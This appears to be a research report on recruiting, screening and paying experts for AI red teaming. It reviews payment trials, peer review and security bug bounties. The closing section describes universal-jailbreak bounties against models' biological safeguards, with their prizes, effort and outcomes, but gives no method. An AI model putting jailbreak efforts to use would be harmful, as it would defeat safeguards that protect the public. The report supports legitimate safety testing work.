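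Automated scoring is cheap, quick and consistent across hundreds of applications, but it may favor people who write well about red teaming over people who are good at it. "Ethics" is especially hard to grade from a paragraph, because a dishonest applicant knows what to write. An evaluator can test its scoring by checking whether high scorers later become active and find more flaws. To learn whether it is turning away good people, it also has to admit a few low scorers at random, since rejected applicants leave no results to compare. For work with dangerous material, these low scorers should first pass the same identity and security checks as everyone else.

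### Checking expertise

Being on a list of specialists is weak evidence of expertise. In one randomised payment trial that used a purchased list of neurologists, 257 of the 879 people who finished (29%) were not neurologists. If the same share of participants in a virology baseline were not virologists, and they scored 10% where the virologists scored 30%, the published average would be about 24%.

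The easiest checks should come first. An evaluator can confirm a degree, post or licence with the body that granted it, and should write to the candidate at an address on the employer's website instead of the one on the application. These checks catch an impostor using a real scientist's name, but they do little to establish skill, because a virologist who studies how viruses spread through a population may never have grown a virus.

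Publications are better evidence of a candidate's subfield. The evaluator should look for recent papers that used the relevant methods and ask the candidate which parts they did, since a paper with twenty authors may have had only two who did the lab work. For security researchers, the equivalent is a record of disclosed vulnerabilities, many of which are listed in a public catalogue and credited to the finder. Neither record should be compulsory, because exploit developers at defence contractors may have nothing they can show, and requiring public work would exclude some of the most capable people in the field. References from two people who have worked with the candidate, but do not work with each other, can be accepted instead.

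The next step is a short work sample taken from the job itself. A candidate who will judge model answers could mark one sound answer, one with an obvious mistake and one with a mistake that only a practitioner would notice. An hour is enough, and the evaluator should pay the candidate for it. The material should be harmless, because a protocol for an ordinary laboratory virus tests the same skill as one for a dangerous virus. Before giving access to any restricted model, the evaluator should check the candidate's identity with an official document and a live video call.

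Marking the samples usually takes another specialist. In its job advertisement *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The person hired will review bounty applications and invite known experts to strengthen the pool. A small evaluator that cannot hire such a person could borrow two specialists for an afternoon.

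Two markers are better than one, provided they work separately and come from different laboratories. Simple agreement between them can mislead, because two markers who accept nearly everyone will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two markers each accept 45 of 50 candidates and agree on 42 (41 acceptances and one rejection), or 84%. If each had accepted 90% of candidates at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, barely better than chance. If they had instead each accepted 25 candidates and agreed on 40, their agreement would be lower, at 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. A low kappa usually means that the marking guide is vague or that the experts disagree about what good work looks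 like. The evaluator should find out which before it rejects anybody.

### Impostors and AI-written answers

People pose as specialists for several reasons, including the fee and early access to a model with weakened safeguards. The anger at Mohan and colleagues' booth shows how much people can want a reward they do not qualify for, and it is easier to misstate one's eligibility on an online form than in person. Organised fraud is a more serious worry. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over schemes in which North Koreans with stolen or fake identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. A red-teaming programme that engages someone for five hours may check identities less carefully than those employers, who had strong reasons to know whom they were paying.

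AI has also made take-home sets of hard questions, the test evaluators would most naturally use, less reliable. The best models now outscore virologists on such questions and solve short exploitation challenges, so anyone with a subscription could get a high mark. Written plans are no more reliable, because a chatbot can draft them in seconds. On its 2025 bounty forms, OpenAI asked for a brief track record and a 150-word plan. On the form for the 2026 programme, it asks only for name, affiliation and experience, so more depends on whoever checks those details.

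A take-home test can become much less useful when applicants use AI models, as an invented example shows. Of 100 applicants, 30 are real specialists. The test passes 90% of the specialists and 20% of the others, so 27 specialists and 14 others pass, and about two-thirds of those who pass are specialists. If the others use a good model and 80% of them pass, 27 specialists and 56 others get through. Only about a third of those who pass are then specialists, barely more than the 30% in the original pool.

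A live conversation can screen out many non-specialists. If 90% of specialists and 10% of everyone else in that second group pass, about 24 specialists and six others remain, so four in five are genuine. The most useful questions are about the candidate's own work, such as which experiment failed, what they tried next, and why they chose one cell line over another. The interviewer should follow up on details and share a faulty protocol on screen for the candidate to talk through. Candidates can also use AI assistance during a live conversation, so passing doesn't guarantee expertise. The conversation works best when the interviewer knows the field well enough to notice a fluent answer that is slightly wrong.

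Banning AI from every screening task would be a mistake, because many specialists now use it in their ordinary work. If the job allows a model, the work sample can allow one too, and the marker can look at what the candidate corrected. A human baseline should exclude AI, because if a virologist pastes the questions into a chatbot, the evaluator ends up comparing one model with another. The evaluator should state the rule on AI use in the invitation and supervise at least part of the test.

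The evaluator and the candidate each need to verify the other. A security researcher who is wary of strangers may ignore a message that asks for a passport scan and a sample exploit. An evaluator can make itself easy to check by writing from its official domain, naming a staff member whom the candidate can reach through the main switchboard, and waiting until the candidate has reached that person before asking for anything sensitive.

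## What randomised trials show about payment offers

Interest was the weakest step in the recruitment funnel, and money is the obvious way to raise it. In many trials, medical researchers have randomly assigned doctors and scientists different payment offers for answering a questionnaire. Because the questionnaires mostly took between 4 and 20 minutes, the trials are good evidence on whether payment gets busy specialists to answer an invitation, but much weaker evidence on whether it gets them to agree to many hours of testing.

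Payment offers are either prepaid or promised. A prepaid incentive is money or a gift given before the work, whether or not the person then takes part. A promised incentive is paid only after the work is done.

### How much to offer

Keating, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2008) posted a survey to 578 doctors in northern California who treated lung or bowel cancer, with a prepaid cheque for either $20 or $50. The response rate was 52.1% with $20 and 67.8% with $50. Doctors who got $50 also replied sooner, with more than 42% answering the first mailing, compared with 30.8% of those who got $20.

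A later trial tried more amounts in much less promising conditions. Hawa, Bane and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys*, emailed a purchased list of American neurologists, whom they had divided at random into five groups. Each group saw a different promised gift card in the subject line, or none. (This is the trial in which 29% of the people who finished were not neurologists.)

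| Promised card | Emails delivered | Finished | Completion | Extra finishers over the row above | Cost of each extra finisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4,185 | 46 | 1.1% | – | – |
| $10 | 4,165 | 76 | 1.8% | 30 | $25 |
| $20 | 4,160 | 86 | 2.1% | 10 | $96 |
| $50 | 4,162 | 104 | 2.5% | 18 | $193 |
| $75 | 4,148 | 119 | 2.9% | 15 | $248 |

The last column comes from the counts, and it is the number to budget with. A higher offer goes to everyone who finishes, including people who would have done the work for less. If n₁ people finish at price p₁ and n₂ finish at a higher price p₂, then

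cost per extra response = (n₂p₂ − n₁p₁) ÷ (n₂ − n₁)

At $50, 104 people finished and earned $5,200 between them. At $75, 119 people finished and earned $8,925. The additional $3,725 brought in 15 more people, or $248 each, though nobody received more than $75. (The table leaves out staff time and a surprise $10 card that the unpaid group got at the end.)

The trend across all five groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect of any single increase in payment is uncertain. Raising the payment to $75 may have added no one, or it may have added about 44 people at a cost of about $134 each. Higher payments did not visibly attract a larger share of people who weren't neurologists. Neurologists made up between 62% and 71% of finishers in each group, with no clear trend as the payment rose.

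Raising the payment from $20 to $50 multiplied the response by 1.3 in the California trial and by 1.2 among the neurologists. That meant almost 16 more responses per 100 doctors in California, but fewer than one more per 200 neurologists. At the neurologists' best rate, an evaluator with a list of 200 virologists could expect about six to finish, and no plausible gift card would raise that to 20. The trials differ in too many ways to say why their starting response rates were so far apart. The California trial contacted a regional group of doctors by post and paid them in advance, while the neurologist trial used email, a marketing list and promised payments.

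Other surveys that promised payment had similarly modest results. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* offered doctors $10 on completion and sampled 10,000 people to get 420 respondents. *What are memories made of?* is closer to an evaluator's situation. It surveyed a small group of experts on how the brain physically stores memories, offering them $75 by email for about 20 minutes. Of 273 working addresses, 33 produced a response and 25 a finished survey. Neither survey randomly assigned different payments within its main sample, so these figures show only what response such an offer can bring in.

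Larger payments do not always produce a clear gain, even when they are prepaid. Young, Bover Manderski and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Varying Incentives on Physician Survey Response Rates*, posted coffee-shop gift cards worth $25 or $50 to 500 American internists during the pandemic. The response rates were 48.0% and 52.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Including postage, the $50 group cost $6,147 more and yielded 13 more completed surveys, or about $473 for each extra survey. In the California trial, each extra survey cost between $150 and $191, depending on how many of the doctors who did not respond cashed their cheques.

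### Raising the offer later, or letting people choose

About a month after the last reminder, Hawa and colleagues began a second phase of their trial, offering $75 to everyone who had neither finished nor opted out. Completion in this phase was highest (3.0%) among people first offered nothing and lowest (1.9%) among those offered $75 from the start.

Across all phases combined, lower opening offers reduced spending on gift cards. The group that started at $50 ended with 192 finishers for $11,800, while the group that started at $75 ended with 193 for $14,475. The group that started at $10 ended with 166 finishers for $7,510. The difference between 166 and 192 could be chance, so starting at $10 may have lost few finishers.

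This tactic is less attractive in a small field. Virologists talk to one another, and those who said yes at $50 may resent hearing that colleagues who ignored four reminders got $75. If the evaluator topped up the early finishers to $75, nearly all of the saving would disappear. Specialists the evaluator plans to invite again would also learn to wait for the higher offer.

Another way to avoid overpaying is to let people choose their own payment. Turnbull, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing Physicians to Choose the Value of Compensation for Participation*, emailed 1,850 intensive-care doctors about a five-minute survey. Some invitations offered no payment. The others let the first 100 people to finish choose an Amazon gift code worth up to $50, and asked them to consider that the money came from a student's limited budget. The response rate was 39.2% with the offer and 33.2% without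 it, a difference of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.5 to 10.5). Half the responders who were offered payment answered within 0.8 days, compared with 6.6 days for those who were not.

Of the 314 eligible doctors who finished in the paid group, 203 took nothing, 89 took the full $50, and 22 took a smaller amount. The offer therefore worked mainly as a chance to decline payment. It cost about $4,900, or roughly $100 for each extra response, while paying $50 to every finisher would have cost $15,700.

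The trial had no group with a fixed $50 payment, so it cannot show that offering a choice raised the response rate. The deadline pressure of "first 100" and the appeal to sympathy may have raised it just as much. An AI developer could not credibly claim to have a student's budget, and a specialist who gave up a day's fee out of politeness might not work for the developer again. The option to decline payment is still worth including, because OpenAI has found that some outside assessors do not want to be paid.

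Offering to give the fee to charity may not recruit many specialists. *The effectiveness of recruitment strategies on general practitioner’s survey response rates*, a systematic review, includes a 1997 trial by Deehan and colleagues that compared cash with donations. The odds of responding (the share who respond divided by the share who do not) were 3.14 times as high with £10 in cash as with no incentive, and 2.22 times as high with £5. With a £10 donation, they were only 1.20 times as high, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.69.

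### Paying before or after the work

The timing of a payment can matter more than its size. James, Ziegenfuss and colleagues (2011), in *Getting physicians to respond*, took American doctors who had not answered earlier mailings of a survey and randomly assigned them to four versions of a $25 payment:

- Cash in the envelope brought a 34% response.
- A cheque in the envelope brought 20%.
- A promised cheque brought 10%.
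- A promised cheque that also required the doctor's social security number brought 8%.

Sending $25 in cash upfront produced more than three times the response rate of promising a $25 cheque. The cash was more expensive because the two-thirds who did not respond could keep it. Each extra response gained by sending cash instead of promising a cheque cost about $92. This is well below the $193 and $248 per extra response for the last two increases in the neurologists' promised payments, though the trials are too different for an exact comparison.

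Hawa and colleagues considered prepayment too expensive for their long list. At $25 each, it would have cost more than half a million dollars. For a list of 200 virologists, it would cost $5,000, so the method is affordable in a small field.

Prepaid cheques waste less money than prepaid cash, because many go uncashed. *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks* (Wiant, Geisen and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of American cancer doctors whose offices had confirmed by telephone that they were eligible. A randomly chosen three-quarters got a $50 cheque with the questionnaire, and the rest were promised one for completing it. Of those sent the cheque, 41% completed the survey, compared with 29% of those promised it. Among the prepaid doctors, only 6% of those who did not respond cashed the cheque, and 16% of those who completed the survey never cashed theirs. The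 cashed cheques came to about $48 per completed survey, compared with about $121 if the doctors had been sent cash and responded at the same rate.

Prepaid doctors also answered sooner, so the survey needed fewer reminders. Wiant and colleagues estimate that prepayment cut the direct cost of reaching their target by 30%, counting postage, printing, payments and clerical and interviewing staff. The saving depends on how much each reminder costs, so an evaluator that follows up by email would save less, though one whose senior scientists telephone each candidate might save more.

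An evaluator that recruits by email can send a gift card that it can cancel if unused, which is close to sending a prepaid cheque. Wiant and colleagues describe an earlier survey of clinicians in which Chen and colleagues did this. About 64% of respondents redeemed the card, and only one non-respondent did.

The trials so far compare prepayment with promises. *Differential effects of pre and post-payment on neurologists' response rates* (Kanaan, Wessely and Armstrong, 2010) also included a group with no payment. The trial invited the consultant neurologists on the British professional association's list to complete a survey that took around ten minutes. One group received a £10 book token, a second was promised one, and a third was not told of any reward. After two mailings, the response rates were 71%, 54% and 53%. The promise had no detectable effect, while the prepaid token raised the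 odds of responding by a factor of 2.1 over the other two groups combined (95% interval 1.5 to 3.0). The interval is slightly too narrow because the trial assigned whole hospitals to groups, but the analysis treated neurologists at the same hospital as independent.

In a field of 200 people, using the invented rates from earlier, an odds ratio of 2.1 would raise interest from 25% to 41%, just enough for the evaluator to expect 20 finishers. But the neurologists in Kanaan and colleagues' study were asked for only ten minutes, and a book token may do much less to persuade someone to spend a week attacking a language model.

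### A $2 bill and a $200 promise

*A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation* (Marcus, Olfson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in people who had already turned down a large promised payment. The team had first offered 280 American emergency doctors $200 for an 11-minute online survey, a rate of more than $1,000 an hour. After an email invitation and five reminders over about five months, 20 of them (7.1%) had completed it.

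Marcus and colleagues then posted a letter to the 200 remaining doctors whose home addresses they could verify. Each letter was signed by hand, and the envelope had a commemorative stamp and the investigator's handwritten surname. Every letter repeated the $200 offer. Some letters, chosen at random, also contained a $2 bill to keep, a payment card that would be loaded with the $200 on completion, or both.

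| In the envelope | Completed within four weeks |
|---|---|
| Letter alone | 8.8% |
| Letter and unloaded card | 23.3% |
| Letter and $2 bill | 35.6% |
| Letter, card and $2 bill | 29.1% |

Each of the three additions beat the letter alone, although the result for the card by itself was borderline (p = 0.045). The three groups that received something extra did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not establish Marcus and colleagues' conclusion that the $2 bill outperformed the card. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 43 to 57 people. The bill beat the card by 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 points in the card's favour to 31 in the bill's.

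Comparing all the doctors in the trial gives a more reliable result. About 32% of those who got a $2 bill, with or without a card, completed the survey, compared with 15% of those who did not. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Sending the bills to 45 doctors cost $90 and brought in about 12 more completions than the letter alone would have. That is about $7.50 per extra completion, on top of the $200 paid to every doctor who finished.

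The trial cannot show whether the $200 helped, because every group was offered it and no group received a $2 bill without it. It also did not test first approaches, because all these doctors had already ignored months of email. The clearest lesson for an evaluator is that a specialist who does not answer several emails has not necessarily considered the fee and found it too low.

VanGeest, Johnson and Welch (2007), in *Methodologies for Improving Response Rates in Surveys of Physicians*, reviewed 66 reports and found that even small payments improved doctors' response. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2025 review of clinician surveys by VanGeest, Johnson and Kapousouz as showing that unconditional payments raise response rates. The amount still makes some difference when payments are small. In a 1998 trial by Asch and colleagues, included in the general-practice review, the odds of a response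 were 1.83 times as high with a $5 bill as with a $2 bill.

### The wording of the invitation

Most of these trials studied practising doctors, while many of the specialists an AI evaluator wants are researchers. *Evaluating strategies to recruit health researchers to participate in online survey research* (Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of inviting 400 members of three American research consortia to take a survey of about 20 minutes. Each emailed invitation could include any combination of four additions: a promised $50 gift certificate, entry in a draw for $1,000, an "altruistic" appeal about how much the survey mattered to the investigator, and an "egoistic" message about what the participant might gain apart from money. Each of the 16 resulting versions went to between 21 and 27 people.

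Stevens and colleagues report that neither financial incentive significantly affected completion. The altruistic appeal made people more likely to open the survey. The egoistic message seemed to make them less likely to open it, but those who did were more likely to finish. This higher completion rate disappeared when both messages were used together. They conclude that researchers probably respond more to intrinsic motives than to payment. They cite a 2010 trial with 485 British principal investigators, *Effects of a Financial Incentive on Health Researchers’ Response*, as showing a similarly weak response to money.

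The published counts support that conclusion less than the summary suggests. For each addition, this table compares everyone who got it with everyone who did not, by the share of invitees who finished.

| Addition | Finished with it | Finished without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 gift | 39.4% | 34.0% | 5.4 (−4.0 to 14.8) |
| $1,000 draw | 39.9% | 33.7% | 6.2 (−3.2 to 15.7) |
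| Altruistic appeal | 37.5% | 36.1% | 1.4 (−8.0 to 10.9) |
| Egoistic message | 41.0% | 32.7% | 8.3 (−1.1 to 17.8) |

All four intervals include zero and overlap heavily. The $50 gift may have done nothing, or it may have added almost 15 points, close to the larger cheque's effect in California. An evaluator that took "no significant effect" as a reason to offer researchers nothing would be making a serious mistake based on thin evidence.

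Results for single versions of the email are even less reliable. Four of the 25 people who got the plain invitation finished, and two more would have raised that rate from 16% to 24%. The claims about how one message changes the effect of another rest on comparisons between similarly small groups, and with so many combinations tested, some are likely to look significant by chance.

The printed intervals are also inconsistent with the p-values. Stevens and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.56 for the egoistic message's effect on opening the survey, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.75 and a p-value of 0.08, but a 95% interval that excludes 1 should have a p-value below 0.05. The p-values would fit if the printed intervals extended one standard error either side of the estimate, which would make them roughly 68% intervals. The 95% interval for the egoistic message would then be about 0.29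 to 1.07. For the $50 gift's effect on finishing, the printed interval of 1.04 to 1.66 suggests a clear benefit, but the corrected interval is about 0.86 to 2.12, which includes 1.

About 81% of those who received the egoistic message opened the survey, compared with 89% of the others, but 51% of those who opened it finished, compared with 37% in the other groups. Stevens and colleagues suggest that the message put off people with no interest in the topic. If so, an invitation that explains what the work involves and what a specialist might learn from it could bring fewer replies but also fewer late dropouts. That would often be a good trade for an evaluator, because late dropouts cost the most.

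### Reciprocity, trust and attention

To explain why a $2 bill can move someone who has ignored an offer of $200, Marcus and colleagues favour reciprocity, the widely shared sense that people should return favours. Kanaan and colleagues similarly say that neurologists respond to guilt and not to greed. Two other explanations fit many of the same results. Prepayment may build trust, since recipients who doubt that a stranger will ever pay have already been paid. Or it may attract attention, because a banknote in an envelope is unusual enough to make a busy person read the letter.

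The best hint of reciprocity comes from Kanaan and colleagues' second mailing, which neither contained nor mentioned a book token. Among people who had not answered the first mailing, 24% of those already given a token responded, compared with 17% of those offered nothing and 11% of those promised a token. A sense of debt might still have influenced people after a month, when any surprise should have worn off. The difference between the three groups was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

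Doctors in Wiant and colleagues' trial may have left cheques uncashed because they did not intend to help and felt they should not take the money, or equally because they threw the envelopes away unopened. The gap that James and colleagues found between cash and cheques is just as ambiguous. A cheque is easier to overlook than cash, but it is also easier to refuse, since a doctor who leaves it uncashed is under no obligation.

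The main evidence on trust comes from the unloaded card. Doctors could not spend it, yet it appeared to raise the response rate from 8.8% to 23.3%. It may have made the $200 more believable, or a plastic card in an envelope may simply get noticed. James and colleagues' request for a social security number should have put off wary people, but it lowered the response rate only from 10% to 8%. So few people responded to the promised cheque even without the request that the rate had little room to fall.

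Ziegenfuss, Burmeister and colleagues (2012), in *Getting physicians to open the survey*, ran the one fairly direct test of whether drawing attention to a payment raises response. They sent a second mailing to 1,250 doctors, all of whom were promised $25, and put a bright "$25 incentive" sticker on half the envelopes. The response was 15.9% with the sticker and 14.2% without it, a difference that could be chance, so advertising the money on the outside did little, if anything. Attention could still be the reason an enclosed banknote works, because a sticker can make an envelope look like junk mail and has to work before the envelope is opened.

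Each explanation implies a different approach. If people respond out of reciprocity, an evaluator should send a small gift with no conditions. If they lack trust, it might work better to have a respected colleague confirm that the last group of testers was paid on time. If they are simply not noticing the invitation, a phone call might work as well as either. Security researchers are already wary of strangers, and an unexpected payment card sent to their home address could destroy their trust.

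A trial could separate the three explanations by using cards that look alike. One group would get only a letter. The other groups would get the letter with a card, which would be a plain plastic card printed with the survey's address for the second group, an unloaded payment card for the third, and a payment card loaded with a few dollars for the fourth. A gain from the plain card would suggest an effect of attention, a further gain from the unloaded card would suggest trust, and another from the loaded card would suggest reciprocity. The loaded card could also increase trust, because money already on a card is better proof that the sender pays. A follow-up letter with nothing enclosed would help show whether the effect lasts, as a feeling of obligation should.

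Such a trial would need about 210 people in each of its four groups, or 840 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 23% and 36%. That is more virologists than most evaluators will ever contact. An evaluator that split a list of 200 between two invitations could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in interest from 25% to about 44%. Several developers and institutes could detect smaller effects by randomly assigning the same two invitations and pooling their results. They should assign whole laboratories, as Kanaan and colleagues did with hospitals, so that two colleagues do not discover that only one of them got a gift. That would protect goodwill, but the trial would need somewhat more people.

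## Paying for hours, results and quality

The main objection to the physician trials is that they required only minutes of work. Testing a model takes hours or weeks, and a $2 bill would not persuade a specialist to give up a week in the laboratory.

Some of the findings should still apply to longer work. Trust probably matters more there, because a specialist who goes unpaid after 40 hours of work loses far more than one who goes unpaid after filling in a form. Simple paperwork and prompt payment should matter for the same reason. The amounts paid may not apply. A $50 gift card is generous for ten minutes, but for 20 hours it comes to $2.50 an hour and might well offend. Specialists are also more likely to compare the fee for longer work with what else they could do with the time.

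### Paying referees

Journal refereeing is more like red teaming and safety evaluation than filling out a questionnaire is. Refereeing usually takes several hours, only specialists can do it, and editors struggle to find enough of them.

In 2014 the economists Chetty, Saez and Sándor published an experiment that randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. One group had the usual six-week deadline and another had four weeks. A third had a four-week deadline and would get $100 for meeting it. The journal told the fourth group that it would post their turnaround times publicly.

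The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days, and the $100 payment cut it by a further eight. The threat of publicity had a smaller effect, though it worked better on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of the changes much affected how many people agreed to review or the quality of their reports. After the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had been given only the four-week deadline, so being paid did not seem to have made them less willing to work for free.

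For an evaluator, the deadline is the most useful of these methods because it costs nothing. Publishing the names of slow virologists would probably make them harder to retain.

A larger payment had a modest effect at a medical journal. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), Cotton, Alam and colleagues alternated two-week blocks when *Critical Care Medicine* offered reviewers $250 with blocks when it offered nothing.

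| | $250 offered | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 414 | 301 |
| Accepted | 218 (52.7%) | 144 (47.8%) |
| Review submitted | 206 (49.8%) | 127 (42.2%) |
| Median time to review | 11 days | 12 days |
| Median quality score (out of 100) | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), while the difference in submitted reviews was just significant (p = 0.04). Of those who accepted, 94% of the paid group and 88% of the unpaid group submitted a review, so payment may have made people more likely to submit a review as well as to agree to write one. Editors scored only 62% of the reviews, so any difference in quality among the rest would have been missed.

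The journal paid for all 206 reviews, but it would have received about 175 at the unpaid rate, so each extra review cost about $1,640. The true cost could be half that or many times higher, because the 95% interval for the gain runs from almost nothing to 15 percentage points. Cotton and colleagues estimate in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

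Both trials compared paid review with unpaid review, which scholars do for journals because others review their work in return. Few virologists feel a similar obligation to an AI developer, so an evaluator that offered nothing would probably do worse than these journals did, and paying could have a larger effect. A week of attacking a model is also a much bigger commitment than one review, and neither trial shows what fee would secure it.

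### Four ways to pay

An evaluator can pay by the hour, pay a fixed fee for a finished task, pay a retainer to keep someone available, or offer a bounty, which pays only for a qualifying result such as a verified flaw. The choice of contract affects who loses money when the tests find nothing, and what finding nothing means.

| Contract | Who bears the cost of finding nothing | What it rewards | What it means if nobody reports a flaw |
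|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | The evaluator | Time spent, including slow work | The model resisted a known amount of effort, if the logs are honest |
| Fixed fee | The evaluator, though the specialist absorbs any overrun | Finishing quickly | The model may be robust, or the specialist may have stopped early |
| Retainer | The evaluator, even in idle months | Being available | Nothing, unless the evaluator assigned a test |
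| Bounty | The specialist | Being first with a flaw that meets the rules | The model may be robust, or few people may have tried |

Hourly pay suits open-ended attacks and the judging of unfamiliar answers, where nobody knows in advance how long the work should take. A fixed fee suits a human baseline, but a virologist who gets $600 whether the test takes two hours or six has a reason to guess at the hard questions, which would lower the baseline and make the model look better by comparison. A minimum time or a bonus for correct answers would help. A bounty is a bad way to pay judges, since anyone paid for each dangerous answer they identify has a reason to label too many answers dangerous.

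EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes two of these contracts, which the journal *Biology Open* tried side by side. Freelance reviewers earned £220 per manuscript and had one business day to accept or decline. Reviewers on a retainer earned £600 a quarter and had to take every manuscript they were sent, up to three. Both groups had four working days to finish. The retainer cost the journal £200 per review if a reviewer took three manuscripts, slightly less than the freelance rate, but £300 if they took two. In a quarter with no suitable manuscripts, the journal paid £600 for no reviews. For an evaluator that tests a model every few months, the cost of a retainer per job would also depend on how much work there was, but the evaluator may be glad to pay extra for a virologist who is available at short notice.

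The handling editor also scored each review 0, 50 or 100. Reviewers who scored 50 received advice on how to improve, while those who scored 0 received no fee and no further invitations.

*Fast & Fair peer review* reports that every manuscript in the scheme's six-month pilot in 2024 had its reviews and a first decision within seven business days. In the wider version that followed in April 2025, the average review time fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Payment may not explain most of the speed, because the journal had also signed up its reviewers in advance and given them a tight deadline, and it did not assign manuscripts to the scheme at random. The wider version also covered only manuscripts for which the reviewer pool had suitable expertise, and the pool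 is most likely to lack the rarest specialties.

Paying for quality is riskier in safety testing than in publishing, because a developer that can withhold the fee for an "unhelpful" report could, even unintentionally, penalize a tester for reporting problems with the model. The quality score should depend on whether the tester followed the plan, recorded each attempt and explained the reasoning, not on whether the model passed. Ideally, someone outside the product team would assign it.

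### What security bounties show

Software companies have paid bounties for security flaws for decades, and their records show how hackers respond to bigger prizes. Economists measure this with an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in reports ÷ percentage change in reward

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that a 10% larger bounty brings 1% to 2% more reports, an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. They used more than 50,000 valid reports to programmes on HackerOne between 2014 and 2020. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, and on their estimates doubling the bounty would add about half a report a month.

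Sridhar and Ng infer that money is not the hackers' main motive and that firms with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. That conclusion suits HackerOne, where Ng worked, and the data only partly support it. Sridhar and Ng could not control for how serious each flaw was, and they say their figure is probably too low. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners care little about price because they want exposure, while the best hackers care more. The top 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid reports, so an average across all hackers is a poor guide to the people an AI evaluator most wants.

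A later study at Google fits the managers' view. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Across all flaws the elasticity was 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. But reports of top-tier flaws rose from one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of 7.2. For reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional, the elasticity was 2.2.

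These large estimates are based on few reports. Google received about six top-tier flaws before the change and 20 after it, and the 95% interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. The interval for exceptional reports runs from 0.7 to 9, so their true elasticity could be below 1. Google redrew its reward categories at the same time, so some of the rise in top-tier flaws could come from labelling. When Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme that October, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value flaws remained.

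The higher rewards attracted only a small group of newcomers, but they were unusually productive, and researchers who already took part found more high-value flaws than before. A jailbreak that defeats a model's biological safeguards is more like one of these flaws than a routine bug, so the size of the prize may matter a good deal in AI bounties. For minor flaws, a larger prize would mostly mean paying more for reports that would have come anyway.

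Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked the hunters themselves. They had 56 people list what mattered to them, 159 rate the resulting factors, and 24 explain their views in interviews. Each factor got a weight, from which one can work out how often a hunter would rate one factor above another:

chance of preferring A to B = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B)

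Among the benefits of bounty work, money had the highest weight (0.191), followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140). Reputation was second from last (0.048), and gifts such as branded clothing came last (0.013). These weights imply that a hunter would rate money above reputation 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time. This is consistent with the low elasticities, because people can care a lot about being paid and still be unable to find many more bugs when bounties rise.

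Their worst complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by disputes over how serious a bug was and what it should earn. Nine of the 24 interviewees described the strain of not knowing when or whether they would be paid. Data & Society's *Bounty everything* (2022) criticises the same insecurity and argues that the programmes depend on vulnerable workers. One of Akgul and colleagues' participants noted that exploiting a bug becomes more tempting when a programme is frustrating, which should worry anyone who runs a bounty for dangerous jailbreaks.

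More than three-quarters of the hunters who rated the factors were under 30, and many hunted bugs for less than ten hours a week, so a senior virologist might weigh money and reputation quite differently. Fast replies and clear rules are safer to rely on, because probably no profession would object to them.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

AI bounties in biology mostly reward a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every harmful question in a field. Anthropic's 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten forbidden questions, and pay depended on how many the tester got answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody succeeded, and no tester got more than six of the ten answers at the level of detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success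 until Anthropic traced it to a fault in its own setup of the system, which was useful to find.

For a bounty that nobody won, this is unusually good evidence, because Anthropic could estimate the effort from its usage logs. It also shows how little a bounty can cost, since a single $15,000 prize spread over 4,720 hours would come to about $3 an hour.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal one. The challenge drew 339 participants, and four teams, one of which had a universal jailbreak, shared $55,000. The 2024 prototype refused far more requests than later versions did, so this outcome and the earlier one are not a fair test of private against public bounties. They do show that a failed search for jailbreaks is evidence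 only about the system tested.

Prizes have since risen. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, and the program started with people from the 2024 round. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ten biology questions answered with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five and kept the top prize at $25,000. In July, OpenAI doubled the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6.

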